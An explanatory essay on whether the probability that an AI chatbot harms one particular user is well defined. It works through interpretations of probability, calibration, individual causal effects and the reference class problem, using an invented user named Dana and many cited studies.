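# Is the harm an AI system does to one person well defined?

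## What a per-person harm probability would have to mean

A per-person harm probability is a number between 0 and 1 meant to express how likely an AI system is to harm a particular individual. Similar numbers were in use before AI. Doctors quote a patient's risk of cancer, insurers estimate a customer's risk of dying within the year, and software for civil commitment cases may put a named person's likelihood of violence at 26 percent. Statisticians and philosophers have disagreed for decades about what, if anything, makes such a number true of an individual. The question involves the philosophy of probability and causal inference, the part of statistics that studies the effects of interventions.

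Dana, an invented user, lives alone and talks to a companion chatbot most evenings. The chatbot's maker tells her that her chance of harm from it is below 1%.

Nobody can check a claim that the system's chance of harming Dana is "below 1%" until the claim specifies an event and a period. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that harm from one interaction can be improbable while harm from some interaction during the year is much more probable, because the chances add up across people and over time. If Dana has 500 conversations a year, each with an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of harming her, the chance that at least one harms her is 1 − 0.9999^500, or nearly 5%. The maker could still print "below 1%" by using the per-conversation figure. Here, the event is therefore an episode of depression, and the period is the next twelve months.

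### Three claims in one sentence

Even then, the maker's claim might be about how likely Dana is to have an episode of depression this year, how much using the chatbot raises or lowers that likelihood, or whether the chatbot leaves her worse off than she would have been without it. The last of these is one definition of harm among several.

A bad outcome can be likely even if the chatbot does nothing to make it more likely. Suppose 100 people much like Dana use the chatbot for a year and 30 of them have an episode of depression, while 30 of a comparable 100 who don't use it also have one. The likelihood of the bad outcome is 30%, thirty times the maker's ceiling, but the chatbot hasn't changed that likelihood. The maker's claim is therefore badly wrong if it was about the outcome, but right if it was about the chatbot's influence. A newspaper that reported depression in three out of ten users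 would have the rate right, but that rate would not be evidence against the product.

Even if the chatbot doesn't change the total number of depressive episodes, it may still harm some people. Each person would be either depressed or well with the chatbot, and either depressed or well without it, so there are four types of people. All three populations below have 30 episodes with the chatbot and 30 without it.

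| Population of 100 | Depressed either way | Depressed only with the chatbot | Depressed only without it | Well either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same thirty people | 30 | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Some overlap | 9 | 21 | 21 | 49 |
| No overlap | 0 | 30 | 30 | 40 |

The chatbot harms nobody in the top row, but in the bottom row it harms 30 people and spares 30 others. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) gives a similar example from product testing. If half of users click under the old version of a website and half click under the new one, the change may have affected no one, or it may have won over half the users and lost the other half. If users are split equally among those who would click under both versions, under neither, under only the old one, and under only the new one, the average effect is zero. The fraction harmed, meaning the share of people whose outcome is worse with the change than without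 it, is a quarter.

### What the probability could be

People interpret percentages differently. In *On Individual Risk*, Dawid (2018) describes a survey in which Gigerenzer and colleagues asked pedestrians in five cities what a 30% chance of rain tomorrow means. Some thought it meant that three in ten meteorologists expected rain, and a woman in Amsterdam thought it referred to the amount of rain. Theorists disagree too. Dawid sorts their accounts into "groupist" ones, which assign probability to collections of cases, and "individualist" ones, which assign it to single cases. An individual risk, a probability said to belong to one person, fits easily only into individualist accounts.

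On the frequency reading, a probability is a proportion, such as the number per thousand who become depressed among users who resemble Dana in stated ways. A more idealised version imagines an endless sequence of cases and uses the value the proportion settles towards. Counts are public, which makes this reading attractive, but it has trouble with single cases. If only actual cases count, a coin that someone tosses once has a probability of heads of either 0 or 1, however lopsided the coin. Richard von Mises, who built a mathematical theory on the endless-sequence version, accepted this limit and wrote that "probability of death", said of one person, "has no meaning at all for us". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) replies that on this theory the phrase has no meaning for a million people either, since a million is still finite. Dana also belongs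 to many groups with different proportions, a difficulty known as the reference class problem.

On the degree-of-belief reading, a probability measures somebody's confidence, which is usually defined through bets. If the maker is equally willing to buy or sell, for 80 cents, a ticket that pays $100 if the chatbot harms Dana this year, then the maker's probability of that harm is 0.8%. The prices must be consistent. Someone who prices the "harm" ticket at $1 and the "no harm" ticket at $98 will sell the pair for $99 and then owe $100 whatever happens. Beyond this consistency, the most permissive form of the reading requires only that people revise their beliefs by the rules of probability when evidence comes in. Dana's doctor may say 5% where the maker says 0.8% without either being mistaken. Dawid notes that there can be no "unknown probability" on this view, because anyone who must bet will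 arrive at a price.

The probability could also be a single-case chance, or propensity. It would then be a feature of Dana's situation itself, just as a lump of arsenic has a tendency to kill whether or not anybody swallows it. In *Outcome Indistinguishability*, Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020) describe a model like this, in which Nature picks a probability for each person and then draws that person's outcome from it. The philosopher David Lewis linked chance to belief through his Principal Principle. Roughly, someone who learns that an event has a chance of 0.6, and learns nothing else relevant, should believe in the event to degree 0.6. As Dawid complains, the principle gives no guidance on how to find out what the chance is. Some philosophers add that claims about single-case propensities are untestable. Others define propensity as the tendency of a repeatable set-up to produce certain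 frequencies, which makes the probability partly about a group of cases again.

People can mistake a frequency in a group for a fact about one person without noticing. Angelina Jolie wrote in 2013 that her doctors had estimated her risk of breast cancer at 87 percent. Dawid tentatively traces the number to a testing company's website, which gave risks of "up to 87%" by age 70 for people with a mutation in either of two genes. That is a frequency in a group, but Jolie seems to have read it as a fact about herself. Dawid asks whether she was right to. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) answers that she was, provided she understood the risk as something a model constructs. The paper holds that this is true of every probability.

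No single day can confirm or refute a forecast of a 30% chance of rain, but whichever reading a forecaster prefers, many forecasts can be checked together. A weather forecaster's forecasts are calibrated if rain follows on about 30% of the evenings when the forecast was 30%, and the same match holds for the other percentages the forecaster uses.

Calibration is also easy to achieve. In Dawid's example, it rains on half of all days, and a forecaster who says 50% every evening, regardless of conditions, is calibrated. A forecaster who says only 0% or 100% and is always right is calibrated too. A chatbot maker who assigned 0.8% to every user would be calibrated if 8 in every 1,000 came to harm, even if a competent nurse could have identified those eight in advance.

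### What the chatbot changes for one person

None of this addresses cause and effect, which statisticians describe using potential outcomes. Y(1) is how Dana's year goes with the chatbot and Y(0) is how it goes without it, each scored 1 if she stays well and 0 if she has an episode. Dana uses the chatbot, so we can observe Y(1) but never Y(0). Giving up the chatbot next year wouldn't reveal Y(0), because she would be older and would already have used it for a year. Vegetabile (2021), in *On the Distinction Between "Conditional Average Treatment Effects" and "Individual Treatment Effects"*, follows the statistician Paul Holland in calling this inability to observe both outcomes the fundamental problem of causal inference.

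The individual treatment effect is the difference Y(1) − Y(0) for one person. With outcomes scored this way, it can only be −1 (the chatbot harms her), 0 (it makes no difference) or +1 (it protects her). Since one of the two outcomes is always unobserved, researchers estimate averages instead. If a coin flip decides who gets the chatbot, any other differences between the two groups are due to chance, and the gap between their average outcomes estimates the average effect. Researchers can do the same among people who share recorded characteristics, such as women in their thirties with a past episode of depression. This gives the conditional average effect, which is the expected value of Y(1) − Y(0) given that X = x, where X stands for the recorded characteristics.

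Papers on machine learning often call the conditional average effect an "individual" effect. Vegetabile objects that it need not be any individual's effect, because it averages over everything the researcher didn't record. In one of Vegetabile's artificial populations, the treatment changes each person's score by 1 + x + z, where the researcher observes x but not z. For one choice of the correlation between x and z, the conditional average effect is exactly 1 at every value of x. Someone who looked only at these averages would conclude that the treatment works equally well for everyone, but the effect is negative for a little over a third of the population.

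A single trial also supports many conditional averages. Another of Vegetabile's examples has two recorded traits, x₁ and x₂. The average effect is x₁² + 1 among people with the same x₁, and 3 − x₂² among people with the same x₂. Someone with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2 therefore belongs to one group that gains 2 on average and another that loses 1 on average, and both averages are correct. Her own effect is z² − 2, where z is a trait that nobody measured, and it can be positive or negative depending on z.

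The effect on one person may not be the single fixed number that the notation suggests. Bynum, Perrett and colleagues (2026), in *Not Just Why, but When and for Whom*, argue that the effect on a single unit, such as a school trying a new curriculum, can vary from one occasion to the next, and can vary by pure chance on the same occasion. In one of their simulations, the effect on a given occasion is x − 2v plus noise, where x is recorded and v is an unrecorded circumstance that varies around the unit's own typical level. For a unit with x = 1 and a typical v of 1, the average effect among all units with the same record is +1, but the unit's own average over many occasions is −1. On an occasion when v is 0.2, the effect before noise is +0.6. For Dana, v might be how little company she has in a given month. "The effect of the chatbot on Dana" would then refer to several quantities, which might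 not all have the same sign.

### Undefined, unknowable or badly estimated

Critics who call a per-person harm probability meaningless or unreliable may be making any of three complaints, and the disputes depend on which one they mean.

The most radical objection to a per-person harm probability is that it is not well defined. The phrase refers to no quantity, so there is no unknown value. Von Mises held this view about one person's probability of death. Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) hold it about clinical risk scores in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, where they write that "truly individual risks do not exist".

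A quantity can also be well defined but unknowable. In Kallus's terms, a quantity is identifiable if unlimited data, together with the stated assumptions, would fix its value, and the fraction harmed is not identifiable outside special cases. The three populations in the table would look the same in a trial of any size that recorded only who used the chatbot and who became depressed. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2023) gives a similar example for probabilities. Every day might have a one-half chance of rain, or God might have picked half the days at random, before the start of time, to be certain of rain and left the rest certain to stay dry. We could not tell which is true from records of wet and dry days.

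The mildest objection to a per-person harm probability is that it exists and data could reveal it, but the estimate is poor. Barreñada and colleagues measured how much such estimates vary by training 59,400 models to estimate the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant and applying them all to the same 100 patients. When the models differed only in the random sample of patients they were trained on, the middle 95% of estimates for a given patient spanned 0.22 on average with 400 training cases, but only 0.04 with 10,000. More data reduces this ordinary estimation error. When the modelling method, the way of measuring the tumour and the hospital that supplied the data also varied, the average span was 0.39 even with 10,000 cases, although the models separated malignant from benign tumours well across the whole group. Some of that spread isn't error, because models trained on patients from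 Leuven, Rome and Malmö partly describe different populations and so estimate different probabilities.

The complaints call for different responses. If the estimate is bad, the speaker needs more data or a better study. If the quantity is unknowable, the honest options are to give a range or add an assumption. If it is undefined, the speaker has to make some other claim. Yet the complaints often appear together. Barreñada and colleagues deny that individual risks exist and also measure how uncertain the estimates of them are. Roth and colleagues call individual probabilities "fundamentally unknowable" and later doubt whether learning the true ones is even a meaningful goal. A strict frequentist could call Dana's 0.8% undefined, a believer in single-case chances could call it unknowable, and a statistician who takes it for the rate among users like her could call it badly estimated.

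Three views of the probability come next. The first is that no person has a risk of their own, the second is that a person has a risk relative to stated information, and the third is that predicting outcomes for very many people at once removes most of the arbitrariness. Two views of harm follow. One compares Dana's outcome with what would have happened to her otherwise, and the other judges the system without making that comparison for individuals.

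## The view that no person has a risk of their own

The most sceptical view of per-person probabilities is that a figure such as 0.8% can be true of a group of chatbot users but never of Dana. The physician Ralph Stern (2010), in *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem*, traces the argument to the English logician John Venn. In 1866 Venn observed that every individual has "an indefinite number of properties or attributes observable in it" and so belongs to an indefinite number of classes, which may have different rates. Suppose that 3% of the chatbot's users in their thirties have an episode of depression within a year, and that 12% of the users who live alone do. Dana is 34 and lives alone, so she belongs to both groups, and the counts don't establish either rate as her own risk.

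Let T be the set of people who have the outcome, and let freq(T|R) be the share of a group R who are in T. This reference class problem arises when a person belongs to two groups, R₁ and R₂, neither group lies wholly inside the other, and freq(T|R₁) differs from freq(T|R₂). The rate among people who belong to both groups would help, but nobody has counted them. Thorn notes in *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem* that the two known rates place no constraint on the rate in the overlap unless one of them is 0 or 1. If each of Dana's groups has 1,000 members and 30 people are in both, all or none of those 30 could become depressed without changing the 3% or the 12%.

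A person's probability can vary widely with the group used to calculate it. Bolinger's *The rational impermissibility of accepting (some) racial generalizations* uses a legal puzzle from the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, in which the organisers of a rodeo sell 25 tickets but find 500 people in the stands. Alfred is one of the 500. Everyone who paid used cash, and there is no other evidence, so the probability that Alfred didn't pay seems to be 475/500, or 0.95. But if Alfred is a retired teacher, and only 10% of the retired teachers in the stands at past rodeos had sneaked in, the probability based on that group would be 0.1. If he also brought his grandchildren, and the rate among people who bring grandchildren is 33%, the probability based on that group would be 0.33. Nobody has counted the retired teachers who brought grandchildren to this rodeo, let alone the people exactly like Alfred.

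*The Deep Neural Network Approach to the Reference Class Problem* (Buchholz, 2023) describes a case in which a court had to choose a group for a defendant, Charles Shonubi. Officers arrested him at New York's JFK airport in 1991 with 427.7 grams of heroin, and his sentence depended on how much he had carried on all eight of his known trips. Analysts estimated the other seven loads from those of 117 Nigerian smugglers caught at JFK. They could have used all smugglers at JFK, or smugglers anywhere. Shonubi also worked as a toll collector at the George Washington Bridge, so he belonged to that group too.

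### Good models that disagree

Stern complains that risk calculators have encouraged doctors to believe that each patient has one true risk. Stern's main evidence is a study in which Lemeshow and colleagues used two models to predict death in intensive care for the same 11,320 patients. The models had similar calibration and were about equally good at separating patients who died from patients who lived. Their average forecasts differed by only one percentage point. But the two forecasts were 10 to 20 points apart for about a fifth of the patients, and more than 20 points apart for another fifth. The models used 12 and 13 risk factors, and shared only three.

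Two models can differ like this without either being faulty. In an example of Stern's, three of six patients will have some event, such as a heart attack, and three won't. A method sorts the six into a high-risk trio, two of whom have the event, and a low-risk trio, one of whom does. There are three ways to choose which two of the event patients go into the high-risk trio and three ways to choose which of the others joins them, so there are nine such methods. All nine are equally accurate, but each patient who will have the event is in the high-risk trio under six of them and in the low-risk trio under the other three. Her risk is two-thirds or one-third, depending on which method her doctor uses.

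Barreñada and colleagues, whose ovarian tumour models also gave different estimates for the same patients, conclude directly from the reference class problem that individual risks do not exist.

Disagreement between models doesn't show that patients have no true risk, because models would also disagree if every patient had one and each model used only some of the facts that determine it. Similarly, two card players who have each seen a different half of the same hand will give different odds that it wins. To conclude from the many group rates that there is no individual risk, the sceptic has to show that none of the groups is the right one.

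### Looking for the right group

The obvious group to use is the one that resembles Dana most closely. In 1949 the philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended the narrowest class for which reliable statistics are available. But there may be no narrowest class. Men who weigh more than 80 kilograms and men with dark hair are both narrower classes than men, as Buchholz notes, but neither is narrower than the other. If we keep narrowing the class without requiring reliable statistics, it ends up containing one person. The court that first sentenced Shonubi used something like a class of one when it multiplied the 427.7 grams from his last trip by eight.

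Another philosopher, Wesley Salmon, suggested dividing a class only by traits that change the rate, and stopping when no known trait does. This keeps the class from shrinking for no reason, but it makes the right class for Dana depend on which relevant traits researchers have found so far.

Dawid considers what would happen if a person were described in more and more detail. If the rate in the matching group settled towards some value, that value would be the person's "deep" risk, and it could reasonably be called the person's own. Dawid sees no clear reason why the rate should settle and little evidence that it does. Evidence would be hard to collect, because the matching group shrinks with every added trait. Suppose the chatbot had a billion users and each yes-or-no trait halved the number who matched Dana. After 19 traits, about 1,900 users would be left, roughly enough to measure a 1%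 rate to within half a percentage point. After 30 traits, only Dana would be left, and the rate would be 0% or 100%. Somewhere between 19 and 30 traits, the group would become too small to show whether the rate was settling.

Considering more traits can also reverse a comparison. In *Explaining the Justificatory Asymmetry between Statistical & Individualized Evidence*, Bolinger cites admissions to the University of California, Berkeley, in the autumn of 1973. The university admitted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women. Within departments the pattern went the other way, but women had a lower overall rate because they had applied in larger numbers to the most selective departments. Someone who knew only an applicant's sex would have thought that being a woman counted against her. Learning her department would have reversed that judgment, and learning a third trait might have changed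 it again.

When there are no data on the overlap between two groups, Reichenbach's advice was to draw no conclusion and collect more. Thorn argues that one can often do better. The method is easiest to see with another of Bolinger's examples, in which 95 of the 100 prisoners in a yard attack a guard. Alex was in the yard, so he seems 95% likely to have taken part. But he is also a pacifist, and only 5% of pacifists ever take part in assaults. Thorn would form every pair of one prisoner from the yard and one pacifist, then keep only the pairs in which both people took part in an assault or neither did. Alex paired with himself is one of these. If the rates in the two groups are r₁ and r₂, the share of the remaining pairs who took part is

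r₁r₂ / (r₁r₂ + (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)).

For Alex this gives exactly one half, which seems right because the evidence on each side is equally strong. For Alfred, combining the 0.95 for people in the stands with the 0.1 for retired teachers gives 0.68.

One half may be a sensible degree of belief about Alex, but the actual rate among pacifists who were in the yard could still be anything. Applied on its own, the formula also leaves out how common the outcome is in general. Suppose 1% of all users become depressed, and Dana belongs to two groups in which 2% do. The formula puts her risk at 0.04%, although belonging to each group seems to raise it above 1%.

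### Karl's exam

The shortage of data is only part of the problem. Dawid imagines a student, Karl, who is about to sit a Statistics exam, and supposes that there are unlimited records of exam results. Karl's risk of failing could be the share of his other exams that he fails, say 10%, or the share of other students who fail Statistics, say 40%. The 10% suits someone who knows of no difference between Statistics and Karl's other exams, and the 40% suits someone who knows of no difference between Karl and the other students. It would be better to use the results of all students in all exams to work out both how able Karl is and how hard Statistics is, which Dawid says is possible in principle but takes advanced mathematics.

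If Karl can resit Statistics as often as he likes, his risk of failing could also be defined as the share of his attempts that he fails in the long run. Information about other students or other exams would not change this number, so it looks much more like a risk of Karl's own.

But suppose that Karl gains confidence whenever he passes and loses it whenever he fails. Dawid models this with an urn that starts with one red ball, for a pass, and one green ball, for a failure. Each attempt is a random draw, after which the ball goes back in with another of the same colour. Karl's probability of failing the first attempt is one half. Over many attempts the share of failures settles, but it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 1, depending heavily on which colours come up early. If Karl ends up failing 90% of the time, that doesn't mean his risk was 90% at his first attempt, because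 early failures may have raised it. The same difficulty would arise for Dana if one episode of depression made another more likely.

### Other readings of probability

Most of these examples use frequencies, but Alan Hájek's *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007) argues that other interpretations of probability face the same problem. The classical theory counts equally likely possibilities, so its answer depends on how they are listed. Two coins can land with no heads, one head or two, which suggests that the probability of two heads is 1/3, but if the order of the coins matters, there are four possibilities and the probability is 1/4. The logical theory treats probability as the support that evidence gives to a claim, which makes a claim's probability depend on the evidence used. Theories that define a propensity as the tendency of a repeatable set-up have to specify the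 set-up, and "Dana uses the chatbot" could have a different tendency from "Dana uses the chatbot in the winter after losing her job".

A permissive degree-of-belief theory does avoid the reference class problem, because it lets Dana's doctor hold any consistent set of beliefs. Hájek objects that such theories leave it obscure why anyone should act on the resulting numbers. If the theory also requires the doctor's beliefs to match observed frequencies, the doctor has to decide which group's frequencies to match. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, makes a similar reply to Jonathan Fuller's proposal to read medical probabilities as degrees of belief about individual patients. Devanesan argues that the proposal "misidentifies the real issue", because the doctor still has to decide which objective considerations should shape the belief.

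Hájek distinguishes two versions of the problem. The metaphysical problem is what Dana's probability is, given that it seems to change with how we classify her. The epistemological problem is which of the available numbers she should rely on when deciding whether to keep using the chatbot. Hájek thinks the metaphysical problem disappears if all probabilities are conditional on something, but concedes that the epistemological problem remains. Thorn's formula addresses only the epistemological problem, because it gives Dana a number to act on but doesn't show that the number is a fact about her.

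### Chances fixed by mechanisms

Defenders of individual risk can reply that the chance of a single event doesn't depend on how anyone groups it with others. When each parent carries one faulty copy of the gene behind cystic fibrosis, the way reproductive cells form gives each child a one in four chance of inheriting two faulty copies, wherever the parents live. Perhaps Dana's brain, history and circumstances fix her chance of depression in the same way. The 3% and the 12% would then be rough estimates of that one chance, and Stern's models would give different results because they leave out different factors that affect it.

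The reference class problem does not rule this out, but the chance is hard to discover. For cystic fibrosis, researchers understand the mechanism and have checked the one-in-four chance against many families. For Dana, they would need to know everything that affects her mood and exactly how, or to rerun her year many times from the same starting point. Her actual year supplies one outcome, which is compatible with any chance strictly between 0 and 1. The chance would also change during the year, so a statement of it would need a date. It might be low in January and much higher on the day she lost her job.

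Determinism, if true, would make things worse for the maker. The state of the world on 1 January, together with the laws of nature, would settle whether Dana becomes depressed that year, so her chance would already be 0 or 1. If 8 users in every 1,000 become depressed, "below 1%" would be true of 992 of them and false of the other eight, and the maker would not know which eight. Alfred's case is like this whether or not determinism is true, because he has already either paid or not paid. Dawid illustrates the point about determinism with a coin toss, which might be perfectly predictable to someone who knew the position and momentum of every molecule in the thumb, coin, table and air. Quantum effects might prevent that, but if they are all that keeps Dana's chance away from 0 and 1, nobody knows how to calculate it, and there is no reason to expect it to be near 0.8%.

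Dawid has some sympathy with the response that nobody meant to include details as fine as molecules. With a more ordinary level of detail, the probability of heads might settle at a stable value between 0 and 1. A single toss could then have a chance between 0 and 1 even if determinism is true, but someone has to decide which details are ordinary enough to count, and this amounts to choosing a reference class. Dawid adds that even if this works for coins, it wouldn't justify assuming that a person's probability of dying within the next year is also stable.

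So the sceptic hasn't proved that Dana has no chance of her own. But if she has one, the maker hasn't measured it, so "below 1%" can't describe it.

### Letting a neural network choose the group

A more practical response is to ignore single-case chances and use whichever group gives the best predictions. Cheng (2009), in *A Practical Solution to the Reference Class Problem*, proposes using the methods statisticians use to choose between models. A model's variables define a reference class, so choosing a model also chooses the class. One such method favours models that fit the data closely but penalises complexity. Without the penalty, a model with many variables can fit the people in its data closely but predict badly for anybody new, which is called overfitting. Buchholz objects that this approach fails when very many variables matter and there are relatively few cases, because the penalty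 removes relevant variables and dropping it leads to overfitting.

Buchholz argues that deep neural networks, which pass data through many layers of adjustable weights, can sometimes avoid this trade-off. They can use a very large number of features, which corresponds to a very narrow reference class. In Buchholz's main example, image classification, each picture can have more pixels than there are pictures in the dataset. According to classical statistics, such networks should overfit severely, yet in many settings they fit their training data perfectly and still predict new cases well. A possible explanation is that the standard training procedure, which adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce error, tends to finish with small weights, so features that don't help the prediction have little or no influence. The network would in effect have found a narrow reference class defined only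 by relevant features.

Buchholz limits the claim to making accurate predictions in some instances of the problem, and doesn't claim that a network identifies the provably correct class or a person's true probability. Training can also stop at a solution that isn't the best one, and tiny changes to an input can make some networks predict wrongly. Buchholz concedes that networks do no better than classical methods in many settings.

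Image classification is also a much easier case than Dana's. A photograph of a cat usually contains enough to recognise the cat, so a classifier can be right almost every time. Dana's chat logs almost certainly don't contain everything that will decide whether she becomes depressed next year. Some users with logs like hers would become depressed and others wouldn't, so the best number a network could give her would be the rate of depression among those users. Buchholz also specifies that the "narrowest" class means the narrowest one the available data allow. If the maker started recording how well its users sleep, Dana would move into a different group, and her number could change even though nothing about her had.

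## The view that a person's risk exists relative to stated information

If a risk changes whenever the maker records something new about Dana, it is better understood as a fact about Dana and a body of information than as a fact about Dana alone. Speed is relative in a similar way. A passenger asleep on a train is at rest relative to her seat and moving at 150 kilometres an hour relative to the platform. Neither speed is the real one, but both are facts, and anyone who measures carefully will get the same values. Similarly, "Dana's risk" may be incomplete until somebody states the information it is based on.

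### Conditional probability as the basic notion

Textbooks usually start with unconditional probabilities and define the probability of A given B as a ratio:

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B).

In *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), Hájek treats conditional probability as basic, rather than defining it as a ratio of unconditional probabilities. Easwaran explains in *Conditional Probabilities* that, on this view, the ratio is at best a formula that gives the right values and at worst one that sometimes gives the wrong ones. One difficulty is that the ratio has no value when P(B), the probability of the condition, is zero. If a dart lands at a random point on a board, the probability that it hits the exact centre is zero. Yet the probability that a coin lands heads, given that the dart hits the exact centre, seems to be one half.

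Kim (2012), in *The Reference-Class Problem and the Qua-Problem*, distinguishes two claims that Hájek conflates. The first is that probability is relative to a reference class, and the second is that the ratio is the wrong analysis of conditional probability. Dana needs only the first. Someone can accept the textbook ratio and still insist that the maker state the B on which the probability is conditional.

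Once the information behind each figure is stated, the 3% for users in their thirties and the 12% for users who live alone no longer conflict, because they are conditional on different information. Hájek concedes that this doesn't settle which of them Dana should act on. He suggests that a frequentist could at least give the probability that John Smith will live to 61, given that he is a consumptive Englishman aged 50. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* objects that two mortality tables may give different figures for consumptive Englishmen aged 50, so stating the information isn't enough to determine the probability.

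### From forecasts to frequencies

Dawid's approach might solve this problem. He starts with a forecast for each individual, from any source, and asks which forecasts the observed frequencies rule out. Most others who try to define individual risk start with the frequency in a group and ask whether it applies to a member.

Dawid considers a long sequence of cases, such as people or days. The k-th case has an outcome e_k, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and some background information H_k. All the background information together is the information base. The forecaster announces a probability p_k for each case and may use only the information base. The kind of information can vary between cases, so the maker could have two years of chat logs for Dana and a week's worth for somebody else. Dawid doesn't assume that true probabilities exist, and compares the forecasts only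 with what happens.

The least demanding test is overall calibration, which requires the average forecast to be close to the proportion of cases in which the event happens. A forecaster can't dismiss a failure as bad luck, because the forecaster's own probabilities imply, with probability 1, that the two figures will agree in the long run.

The forecaster who says 50% every evening passes this test wherever it rains on half of all days, even if each forecast percentage is checked separately. This is also true when wet and dry days strictly alternate, a pattern easy to spot within a week.

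Under subset calibration, the checker also compares forecasts with outcomes on subsets of days. The checker must choose these subsets without looking at the outcomes or the background information. This forecaster fails because the forecasts for odd-numbered days average 50%, but it always rains on those days.

Checking forecasts on a list of days fixed in advance still misses less regular patterns. Suppose it rains exactly when the barometer fell the day before, and the barometer falls on half of all days in no particular order. Such a list will contain about as many wet days as dry ones, so the 50% forecaster passes again despite ignoring the available barometer readings. Dawid's strictest test, information-based calibration, lets the checker select days using anything in the information base. Dawid's example is Tuesdays that follow two wet days. Here the checker would pick the days after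 the barometer fell, and the forecaster would fail. Dawid calls forecasts valid if they use only the information base and match the outcomes on every subset a checker could select using it.

If two forecasters use the same information base and both sets of forecasts are valid, the difference between their forecasts must shrink to zero as the sequence goes on. If one forecaster instead kept giving, on some days, forecasts at least 10 percentage points higher than the other's, a checker could pick out exactly those days, because both forecasters work from the information base and the checker can use it too. On those days the two average forecasts would differ by at least 10 points, so the proportion of wet days could not match both.

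This argument would settle a dispute over two mortality tables that keep giving different risks, because at least one of them would fail the test. It also gives a new justification for group rates. The Violence Risk Appraisal Guide sorts offenders into nine categories. If a forecaster may use only an offender's category, valid forecasts must be the same for everyone in a category and equal to that category's actual reoffending rate. Imrey and Dawid call such a rate an individualized risk, meaning the frequency of an outcome in a group matched to a person on chosen characteristics. No other number for the individual passes the test relative to this information, though the sceptic can still say that the rate belongs to the group.

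### What the agreement leaves open

The agreement holds only in the long run. Changing the forecasts for any finite number of people doesn't change the long-run averages, so Dawid concludes that the argument can't attach a definitive risk to any single individual. This problem is hard to see with the nine categories, because a forecaster who changed one offender's number would be treating people with identical information differently. But every user's chat logs are different, so the maker could change Dana's forecast from 0.8% to 80% and the whole set of forecasts would remain valid. The maker is therefore freest to change Dana's forecast when the information is detailed enough to single her out, which is also when the number would look most like her own.

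The argument also doesn't provide a way to find valid forecasts. They may not exist, and no forecasting system can guarantee them whatever happens. If it rained whenever the forecast was below 50% and stayed dry otherwise, any system would fail. Real weather doesn't respond to forecasts, but people do, so a maker who warned its high-risk users might change what happened to them.

The forecasts also depend on who is in the population and their order. Dawid doubts that the method can handle a structure like Karl's, where many students sit many exams many times, because different ways of arranging the attempts in a single sequence could impose inconsistent requirements. A chatbot maker would face the same difficulty with data covering many users, months and product versions.

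Finally, a richer information base gives different forecasts. Suppose that 8 of every 1,000 users have an episode of depression within the year, and that 50 of the 1,000 live alone, including six of the eight. If the maker may use only the fact that someone is a user, the valid forecast is 0.8% for everybody. If the maker may also use living arrangements, it is 12% for the 50 who live alone and about 0.2% for the other 950. Each set of forecasts is valid relative to its own information base, and the richer forecasts average 0.8% across the 1,000 users. Dawid shows that this holds generally. Among people whose forecast is 40% on the poorer base, the richer forecasts will vary but will average 40% in the long run. Even in a deterministic world, where complete information would turn every forecast into 0 or 1, a forecast of 0.8% could be valid for someone who knew less.

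Dawid advises using the richer information if it is available and not speculating about it if it isn't. This advice is harder to follow when different people hold different parts of the information. Suppose the maker has read Dana's logs, her doctor has read her medical history, and each puts her risk of becoming depressed at 5%, compared with 0.8% for users in general. If Dana trusts them and learns only one forecast, she should adopt it. When she learns both, 5% is still right if they reflect the same fact, such as a recent bereavement. But if the logs and the medical history are independent, both among users who become depressed and among users who don't, her risk given both is about 26%. Dawid observes that the right combination of several expert opinions can differ from all of them even when the experts agree.

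### Degrees of belief and the choice of evidence

Doctors already face this problem. Fuller (2020), in *Epidemiological Evidence*, discusses a Mayo Clinic decision aid for statins, which are drugs that lower cholesterol. In the low-risk population it depicts, 3 people in 100 have a heart attack within ten years without a statin, and 2 in 100 have one with it. Fuller thinks medicine wrongly treats the 3% as a physical tendency in the patient. Fuller's first example is a die with 100 faces, three of them grey. It has a 3% tendency to land on grey, which we can discover by examining it. The second is a ball drawn from an urn in which 3 of 100 balls are grey. The probability that the ball is grey is also 3%, but we know this from the other balls. A clinical trial is like the urn, so Fuller reads the 3% as the degree of belief a doctor ought to have about the patient, given the trial.

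Rates of heart attack or stroke range from less than 1% to over 50% across common groups of patients, so 3% could be a bad estimate of one patient's own tendency. This reading avoids that problem because it treats the 3% as a degree of belief, which reflects the doctor's ignorance of where in the range the patient falls and doesn't estimate the tendency. One objection is that a statin acts on arteries, not on a doctor's beliefs. Fuller answers that the doctor can decide by comparing two conditional beliefs: 3% given the evidence and no statin, and 2% given the evidence and a statin.

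Devanesan replies that the patient may also have diabetes, smoke or be an athlete, and that nobody has the rate for her particular combination. Calling the answer a degree of belief doesn't supply that rate. Fuller's rule assumes that the doctor has no other relevant evidence, and a footnote adds that a doctor who has more can treat the 3% as a starting point and update it. But to update on smoking, the doctor has to know how common smoking is among people in this population who go on to have heart attacks, and among those who don't. If the figures were 40% and 20%, the 3% would become 5.8% for a patient who smokes. To add diabetes, the doctor would need to know how common it is among the smokers in each group. These are the same missing counts that caused the reference class problem, so the footnote doesn't answer Devanesan's objection.

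Devanesan's own remedy is to build a causal model of how the various factors produce the outcome, infer the patient's tendency from the model, and match one's degree of belief to that tendency. Knowledge of mechanisms can sometimes make up for missing counts, but it isn't always available. In Devanesan's example, a patient takes two drugs whose separate effects are known but whose combined effect isn't. The benefits might add up, cancel out or turn into harm. Devanesan holds that there is then no rational degree of belief to adopt. Yet the doctor still has to decide whether to stop one of the drugs, and Devanesan accepts that anyone who needs to act must have a degree of belief to act on.

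Fuller's and Devanesan's positions are closer than their exchange suggests. Fuller admits that part of the problem remains, because the 3% is still a fact about a population. Fuller's proposal explains what kind of thing the patient's number is, while Devanesan asks which number it should be.

### Probabilities as model predictions

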